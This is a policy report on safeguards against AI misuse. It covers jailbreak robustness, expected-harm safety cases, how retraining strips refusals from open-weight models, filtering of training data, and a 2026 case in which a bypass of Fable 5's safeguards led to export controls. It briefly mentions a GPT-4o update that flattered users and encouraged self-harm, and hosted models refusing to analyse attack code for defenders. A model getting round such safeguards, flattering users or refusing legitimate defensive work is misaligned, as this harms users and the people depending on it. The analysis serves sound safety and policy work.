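The argument that safeguards make a model safe is also harder to maintain than the argument that the model is too weak to be dangerous. A weak model stays weak even if a thief copies it without its classifiers. Better tools can reveal new abilities in a model after release, but this usually takes a while, whereas a new jailbreak can appear overnight. A developer that depends on safeguards therefore has to keep testing them for as long as the model is in use.

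### Switching safeguards on as a precaution

Across a wide range of capability, tests do not settle whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but its tests could no longer rule this out. In the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company therefore argued that its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

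In July 2025, OpenAI also treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on the web, as "High" in biology as a precaution. A month earlier, it had warned that its models were approaching that level. By December, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI was planning and testing as though every new model could reach "High" in cybersecurity too.

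If a developer will switch on its filters whatever a capability test finds, it doesn't need an expensive test to make that decision, though the test may still be useful for other purposes. A laboratory trial that could reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success would have to be far larger than Active Site's. When a filter adds only about 1% to computing costs, switching it on before testing makes sense.

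The developer still needs capability tests for other decisions, such as whether the model has reached the next threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra. It expanded its safeguard testing and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. These precautions gave OpenAI time to keep testing the model's abilities, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold.

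Developers also decide what to block. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says capability tests inform both the conditions of a release and the design of its safeguards. Without good tests, a developer has to block broadly, as Anthropic did with biology at Fable 5's launch.

Precaution also requires suitable safeguards to be available. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt to further development if a model reached the "Critical" level, until the company had specified safeguards for that level. A developer that always settles for "we cannot rule it out" also never learns how dangerous its models would be without safeguards. Anthropic (2026) had a related problem with its threshold for automated AI research. In February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but found that ruling this out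 was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore published the kind of risk report it would have had to publish if the model had crossed the threshold.

### From the effort of a bypass to expected harm

A release decision depends on how much harm would follow if safeguards were bypassed, while red-teamers can report only measures such as a bypass taking seven hours. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate that harm from red-teaming results. In its example, a hypothetical developer's capability tests have already found serious uplift, so the developer cannot argue that the model is incapable of enabling serious harm.

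The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each of them has gotten the model to fulfill after each hour of work. Bans would interrupt the test, so each time the system would have banned a red-teamer, the developer instead adds the time needed to get a new account to that person's hours. A second team estimates that time by trying to get around the identity checks.

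The developer then puts these times into a model of the attackers. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of serious attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The developer calculates R for a world without the model and again for a world with the guarded model. The difference is the risk the model adds, and the developer releases the model only if that risk is below a threshold set in advance.

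Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. An attacker who needs answers to r requests, and can make use of Q answers a day, would finish in r/Q days with an unguarded model. With safeguards the same progress takes

r/Q + E(r) days

where E(r) is the time spent on bypasses. Suppose a project needs 200 answers at two a day, and each answer costs an extra 0.3 days of jailbreaking. The project then takes 160 days instead of 100. If 30% of attackers would persist for 100 days but only 10% for 160, the safeguards reduce the number who finish by two-thirds.

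A universal jailbreak nearly eliminates this protection, because E(r) stops growing with the number of requests. If finding one takes seven hours, a 100-day project takes only seven hours longer, and hardly anyone gives up. AISI's experts needed about that long on several systems, and they had advantages that most attackers lack. But Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to be more competent than the attackers and at least as well informed, so that the estimate is conservative. By that standard, the time needed to find a jailbreak, as published by AISI, adds almost no protection by itself. The case then depends on banning users and repairing the safeguards.

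The hypothetical developer pays for reported jailbreaks, buys others on black markets if a novice could afford them, and retrains its models against new ones every 24 hours. If its risk estimate is heading above the threshold, it promises to bring the risk back down within a month, restricting access if necessary. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, but they tested it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and nobody fixes it. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to carry out their projects.

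That grace period suits slow projects. Clymer and colleagues count something as an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it, and they leave open the problem of harms that need only a few requests. Many cyberattacks could be among these harms, since the coding agent that RAND tested solved each simulated attack in under an hour. Their example also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it would not be enough for a model that could help a state weapons programme.

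The inputs are mostly expert guesses, and Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a toy model. Using cautious values for every input guards against underestimating the risk, but too much caution could produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which concerns training rather than release, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

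### A worked example with invented numbers

A smaller model is enough to show which inputs matter. Every number in it is invented.

Suppose that 100 people a year make a serious attempt at some grave harm. Each has a 1% chance of success without the model and 2% with its full help, so the uplift is one percentage point. A success causes $1 billion of damage. Only 2% of the attackers can afford to develop their own bypass, but 50% could use a public one. A universal jailbreak becomes public every 100 days, and the developer takes ten days to repair the safeguards, so a public jailbreak works 10% of the time. The share of attackers who can get help at any given moment is, on average,

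0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%

and the added harm is

100 attempts × 6.8% × 0.01 uplift × $1 billion = $68 million a year

With no safeguards it would be $1 billion a year, so these safeguards prevent about 93% of the harm even though people break them several times a year. The table shows what happens when one input changes and the rest stay the same:

| Change | Share of attackers with help | Added harm per year |
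|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | $68 million |
| Twice as many attempts | 6.8% | $136 million |
| Twice the uplift | 6.8% | $136 million |
| Twice the share who can develop a bypass | 8.6% | $86 million |
| Repair takes 20 days | 11.6% | $116 million |
| Repair takes one day | 2.5% | $25 million |
| Each jailbreak works until the next one appears | 50% | $500 million |

Doubling either the number of attempts or the uplift has the largest effect, because it doubles the harm. Uplift is probably the bigger problem in practice, since the best evidence about it is so imprecise. Active Site's trial couldn't rule out a substantial uplift or no uplift at all. If there is no uplift, the added harm is zero, however weak the safeguards are. A developer therefore needs capability tests to estimate its risk well, even if it has already decided to use safeguards.

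Repair time matters most among the inputs the developer controls. Cutting it from ten days to one saves $43 million a year, while halving the share of attackers who can develop their own bypass saves only $9 million. Yet published tests mostly measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, and much less often how long it keeps working. But making jailbreaks harder to find should also make public ones rarer. If a public jailbreak appeared every 200 days instead of every 100, the added harm would fall to $44 million.

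Two of the simplifications could make the result too optimistic. The 2% who can develop a bypass may also be the most capable attackers. If the model raised their chances by five percentage points instead of one, the added harm would be $148 million. The example also assumes that uplift grows evenly over the time someone has access. If a single day of access were enough, almost everyone with a long project could wait for the next public jailbreak, and faster repair would help much less.

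### Should a breakable safeguard stop a release?

Some people would withhold any dangerous model whose safeguards can be broken. Anthropic's original 2023 policy came fairly close to this. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The case for withholding is strongest when a single successful attack could be catastrophic and irreversible. If the damage in the worked example were $1 trillion instead of $1 billion, the added harm would be $68 billion a year, even though the safeguards had prevented 93% of the total.

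But blocking release whenever safeguards can be broken is too crude as a general rule. It would have blocked every system AISI had tested by the end of 2025 that could give dangerous help, whether the jailbreak took ten minutes or seven hours. A limit on expected harm, like the one Clymer and colleagues propose, treats these cases differently. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* goes further, arguing that misuse is a relatively low-stakes problem for models that stay on a company's servers, since people will probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company can then withdraw the model. This is more convincing for cybercrime, where attacks are frequent and often visible, than for biological weapons, where the first serious misuse could itself be a disaster.

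Some people would count only the risk that a release adds to what attackers can already do. If a rival model is equally capable and easier to jailbreak, a sensible attacker will use the rival, so the baseline is the risk from whichever equally capable model is easiest to jailbreak. FAR.AI's leaderboard suggests that leading models can differ greatly in how hard they are to jailbreak.

Suppose, in the worked example, that a rival model with no effective safeguards already gives every attacker an uplift of 0.4 percentage points. The new model can then add only 0.6 points for attackers who get past its safeguards, so its added harm falls from $68 million to about $41 million. If the rival already gave the full percentage point, the new model would add no harm.

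This reasoning is correct for one release at a time, but every developer can use it to excuse a dangerous release. Two companies with equally dangerous, unprotected models could each point out that withdrawing its own model would change nothing while the other remained available, and attackers would keep causing $1 billion of extra harm a year. Each careless release also raises the baseline, and models with downloadable weights can raise it permanently.

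OpenAI and Anthropic both allow this kind of comparison, with conditions. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

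Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives comparison with competitors a larger role. The company no longer promises to keep its own risk acceptably low regardless of what competitors do, because it thinks that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. When this comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also acknowledge any significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small. It promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead, but this promise covers only models that can largely automate or greatly accelerate AI research, not models that are dangerous only in biology.

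A less drastic option than withholding a model is to give verified users more of its abilities than the public gets. For example, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI released Astra broadly but gave only a limited group of testers its full power. In 2024, Anthropic planned to judge applicants for such a scheme on how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was.

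Applied to the worked example, tiered access lowers the uplift available to the public and gives the strongest help to a group that should contain very few attackers. It also reduces the burden of false positives on vetted researchers. However, the vetting becomes a safeguard that people can get around by stealing an account or misusing one they obtained honestly. Small laboratories and independent researchers may also find it harder to qualify than large institutions do.

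Society's defences can reduce the harm even when every safeguard fails. Better vaccines and disease surveillance would limit the damage from a biological attack, and faster software repair would make cyberattacks less likely to succeed. Clymer and colleagues leave such measures out of their safety case but show where they would fit, as a lower D or a lower p(t). These measures reduce harm from attacks using any model, including a rival's. In the example with the rival, attackers cause $400 million of extra harm a year with the rival model and $41 million more with the new one. Perfect safeguards on the new model would prevent only the $41 million, while halving the damage per attack would prevent about $220 million.

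But a developer cannot build these defences alone, and they may take years. Governments have good reason to spend more on preparedness, but the prospect of these defences is a poor reason to release a model before they exist.

### What company frameworks and laws require

None of the main frameworks or laws sets a numerical minimum for robustness, such as a number of expert hours. OpenAI's framework requires a report on how a dangerous capability could lead to severe harm, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk remains. The company's internal advisory group then judges whether that is good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the framework's general directions but calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework,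 after the Hugging Face breach and the first signs that Astra might be "Critical".

Anthropic's policy separates its recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong case that the protections are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". This standard allows for jailbreaks that work only occasionally or that the developer soon fixes. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts, the policy recommends a higher standard, under which even well-funded teams should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably.

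Anthropic expects to meet the first of these standards but does not guarantee it. It commits more firmly to keeping its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. That is a modest minimum, since a team found a universal jailbreak for an early version in the 2025 public challenge.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and how it reviews whether its mitigations are adequate before it deploys a model. The company decides what counts as adequate, so the law is better at exposing companies that don't follow their frameworks than at preventing them from setting weak standards.

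The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, addresses jailbreaks more directly. Signatories agree to use safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking, and to assess whether people can circumvent them. How robust is sufficient is again a matter of judgement, but a signatory that tested its safeguards only with direct requests would struggle to argue that it had complied.

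The legal and voluntary standards also set different thresholds for harm. SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI now has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties and acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. A safeguard could therefore be sufficient under one framework but not the other.

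Developers still make most of these judgements themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Amodei runs Anthropic, which has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Outsiders rarely see whether the released safeguards match the ones the red team tested, or how long the company takes to repair them, but evaluators with that access could check both.

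## Models released with downloadable weights

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware, alter it and pass on copies. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek publish the weights of their leading models, and OpenAI published those of gpt-oss in August 2025. The safeguards on such an open-weight model cannot justify its release, because whoever runs the model controls them.

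### What the developer gives up

A developer can publish its classifiers alongside the weights, but users can trivially disable the classifiers (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). The developer also can't monitor users or ban their accounts, because their requests don't pass through its computers.

Models released with downloadable weights keep their trained refusals, but a small amount of further training removes them at negligible cost. An attacker may not have to do this training, because people have already published thousands of open-weight models altered to disable their safeguards. Customising a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its refusals by accident. A summary of Davies's talk on AISI's testing describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

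The developer also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. It cannot do the same for copies of the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 and retrain its classifier after the Amazon report, but a fix for an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it.

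In the previous section's invented example, publishing the weights would raise the added harm from $68 million a year back to $1 billion, because every attacker able to run the model would permanently have its full help. The developer therefore has to show either that the model cannot give serious help even after being trained to, or that it adds little to what other open models already offer.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

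Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could become if attackers retrained it. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests, but those figures are of little use for judging a model that can be retrained. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did the retraining themselves. They removed the larger model's refusals, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

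Retraining easily reduced the refusal rate to nearly 0%, while scores on general tests held up. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the expert baseline.

The researchers compared the retrained model with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold, and with three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking:

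| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on the other three | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
| SecureBio's four biology tests | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Cybersecurity contests and simulated networks | Equal or worse | Not tested |

Every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints. Extra cyber training barely helped, because most failures came from poor general skills, such as time management and tool use, rather than a lack of cyber knowledge.

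OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below the "High" threshold and added little to the biological risk from existing open models, and these findings contributed to its decision to release the model. The comparison with other open models was cautious in one respect, since Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models and so probably exaggerated the lead of gpt-oss. The conclusion that gpt-oss was below the threshold is less secure, because the researchers had limited training data and fairly simple tools, and did not try to restore the biology documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. Since the weights will still be available, someone may do better in two years' time.

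Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of open releases can add up to a large risk even if each adds little. For example, if each new model scores four points higher than the best open model before it, ten releases raise the best open score by 40 points.

The method is sound, but a model can pass only if it is fairly weak. OpenAI could use o3 as a reassuring comparison because o3 was itself below the threshold. The leading models of late 2026 have reached that threshold, so a developer that ran the same test on one of them should expect the model to fail.

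### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

A developer that wants to publish a stronger model can try to keep it from learning the dangerous material at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model and removed documents related to biological threats for others.

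The training-data filter worked like the cascades that check users' requests. A simple search for listed terms cleared more than 90% of documents, and a small classifier could then judge the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the search flagged. These documents made up about 8% of the main training set and included a lot of harmless biology.

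The researchers tested the models' knowledge with public questions that relate to biological threats but are harmless in themselves. They left out multiple-choice questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In one format, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of those methods.

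Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models were first trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to reverse the filtering would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. Getting the data may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless question set and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material would take more expertise. However, if someone published a good collection of such material, others would no longer face that obstacle.

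Filtering also leaves a gap when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given each paper's summary with the question. A method that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics helped close this gap, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried. They argue that a model with a search tool adds little if the user could have found the same page. This argument is less convincing for a stronger model, which could explain the page to a novice and help apply it.

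The models in this study were weak by commercial standards and answered only short questions, so the results may not carry over to a model that does long laboratory or coding tasks. Partial filtering of the training data may not work at all. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, yet the model's biology scores were about what its general ability would predict.

### Newer work on filtering

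Several 2026 studies tried to make filtering more precise or harder to undo. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model filtered this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 as much computation. When whole documents were removed, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods worked better as models grew. Token filtering slightly reduced knowledge of biology, the nearest subject, and had no noticeable effect on more distant ones.

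Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by periodically training the model to get worse at medical text while it learned everything else. At one billion parameters, restoring its medical ability took 2.1 million tokens of further training, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone. The larger figure is still only about 0.01% of the original training. These counts cannot be compared with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, not whether it could answer questions.

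The least encouraging result comes from specialised biology models, which developers usually release openly. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in proteins. This clearly reduced performance on viral proteins and hardly affected performance on other proteins. The computing needed to restore the lost ability cost more for larger models, but $80 or less even for the largest. Like the earlier estimate, these costs are for an attacker who already has the removed data.

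Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for cybersecurity. A rare fact about a pathogen appears in relatively few documents, whereas people who attack computer systems need much the same skills as people who defend them. OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss failed its cyber tests mainly because it lacked general skill supports this, since a developer cannot remove general skill without ruining the product.

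Filtering training data can also hinder legitimate users. If a model never learned a subject that vaccine researchers need, it is less useful to all of them until someone retrains it, whereas a classifier that wrongly blocks one researcher denies a single answer and the developer can correct it the next day.

### How far behind open models are

The strongest open models trail the strongest closed ones by months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the gap in general ability had averaged four months since January, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Using a different measure, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days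 behind.

Estimates of the gap are slightly longer for cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months. AISI estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that this range had broadly held. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. On three new cyber ranges, the model did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range.

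Open models weaken the case for filtering closed ones, but only for abilities that open models already have. Suppose a filter prevents 93% of the misuse of a new closed model, and that misuse would otherwise be spread evenly over two years. If an equally capable open model appears after five months and attackers switch to it at once, the filter prevents only about 19% of the two-year total. By the time the open model appears, however, the closed developer will have released a stronger model, whose filter will block help that no open model can give.

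AISI calls the time gained an "adaptation buffer", and its value depends on what defenders can do with it. Five months may be long enough to find and repair many software flaws, especially if defenders get the closed model first, but it is too short to develop and stockpile vaccines. The buffer may be longer than estimated for some attackers, because the largest open models need expensive hardware. Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many to run on a home computer.

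### The dispute over release

Much of what researchers know about safeguards comes from open models. Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal directions, for example, required access to the models' weights. Organisations can also run an open model privately and adapt it to their work.

A second benefit is competition. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the best open models can now do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. F5 Labs (2026), part of a security company, lists DeepSeek's V4-Pro at $0.87 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. Developers also have commercial reasons to publish weights. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing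 capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the model on their own machines.

Defenders sometimes need an open model because closed ones refuse to help. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had to analyse the attackers' code. Hosted models refused to process it, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers. Developers of closed models could reduce this drawback of filtering by approving defenders in advance.

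The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that the developer cannot take them back. A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish the weights later, when defences may be better, and loses only some of the benefits in the meantime. This favours waiting when a model's abilities are uncertain and the possible harm is very large. The argument is much weaker for a model that is clearly less capable than those already available.

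Casper and colleagues suggest a middle course in which developers first offer limited access, watch for unexpected uses, and then decide whether to publish the weights. Moonshot followed this order with Kimi K3, but published the weights only about ten days after launching its own service. That may be long enough to notice obvious misuse, but it would be too short to repeat a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

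## Releases restricted or delayed over safeguards in 2026

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can limit who uses the model or withdraw it after release. Anthropic and OpenAI held back or withdrew leading models four times in 2026, twice because the US government told or asked them to. The best-documented case is Fable 5, which Anthropic took offline three days after launch over a bypass the company considered minor.

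### One model in two forms

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use its strongest models to find and fix flaws in important software.

Anthropic had already decided not to give the public Fable 5 without safeguards, so the case for releasing it depended on them. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic told the government about the launch several times and heard no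 objection.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June asked developers to give the government new models for testing 30 days before general release. The order made this testing voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing.

### From the bypass to the directive

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 in the first days after its release. Its researchers found a way to get the model to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that the cyber abilities of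 every leading model worried him. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The directive required the company to get government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

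US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The directive therefore covered foreign customers living in America and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

### What worried the government

Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern, according to Anthropic, so most of what outsiders know about the government's reasoning comes from unnamed officials. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos's level. The official said any model at that level would have to go through the administration to make sure the government's own security was strong enough. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's attitude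 and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had "moved to fix or pause access".

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, puts the argument more clearly: Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too risky for the public, so if people can easily get past Fable 5's safeguards, Fable 5 could be just as risky. The argument is sound, but only if the bypass unlocks the abilities Anthropic was withholding, rather than just those that weaker models already offer.

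The bypass may have triggered the controls without being the whole reason for them. The directive also covered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and goes only to chosen partners, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards shows little about it. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. The Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

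Anthropic and the administration were already in a dispute over military use of Claude, which had led the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk. Officials may therefore have been less willing to believe Anthropic's claim that the bypass was minor.

### Whether the bypass was dangerous

Anthropic replied that anyone could get the same help from other models. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.7 all identified the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Even much weaker models could reproduce Fable 5's exploit demonstration.

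These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave an attacker no uplift. They are weaker evidence about the limits of the bypass technique, because easy flaws cannot be used to distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Settling that question would require checking whether the technique also unlocked work that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic says it did not.

Before the directive, Anthropic had sent Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had helped negotiate exemptions for defensive work in an international export-control agreement. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws, that the model did ordinary defensive work on it, and that the researchers had to complete several steps by hand. She argues that removing this ability would make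 the model worse at repairing software.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that they described Mythos-class models as good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Their support shows how much defenders wanted the model but does not independently confirm what the bypass could do. Moussouris, whom Anthropic had chosen, believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. Kahn also points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same behaviour to look for weaknesses.

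Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, criticized the legal basis for the controls, telling Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick had relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

### The repair and the return

Anthropic's technical staff began meeting officials in Washington on 14 June, and by 16 June the talks were deadlocked. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

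Anthropic then trained the classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The US testing centre CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after almost 19 days offline.

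The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it does not show that the classifier would stop others. The repair may also have made little difference to attackers, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. Moussouris was wrong that nobody could block the behaviour, but right that blocking it would make the model less useful to defenders, since the new classifier also interrupts routine coding more often.

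Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and to set aside computing power for government research. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to collaborate on future releases and report malicious activity. Officials had originally demanded that Anthropic either fix the bypass or withdraw the models. Because the new classifier, CAISI's tests and these promises all came before the controls ended, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to ending them.

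### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

In June Anthropic called the bypass narrow and officials called it dangerous, and they had no agreed way to compare those judgements. In July Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
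|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Other available tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets or tasks it works on | One flaw only | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
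| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The total determines a level from 0 to 4, named informational, low, medium, high and critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

Adding the scores may seem odd, because the factors multiply in practice. A jailbreak that helps twice as much on each task and works on twice as many tasks could do four times the harm. But logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

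log(gain × breadth × ease × availability) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(availability)

A sum therefore makes sense if each axis is also roughly logarithmic. It fails when the capability gain is zero, because the product is then zero however large the other factors are. Under the draft, a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is therefore level 0, and the assessor ignores the other three axes.

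Under this rule, the jailbreak in Anthropic's Log4Shell example is rated severe for December 2021 but level 0 today, because ordinary scanners now detect the flaw.

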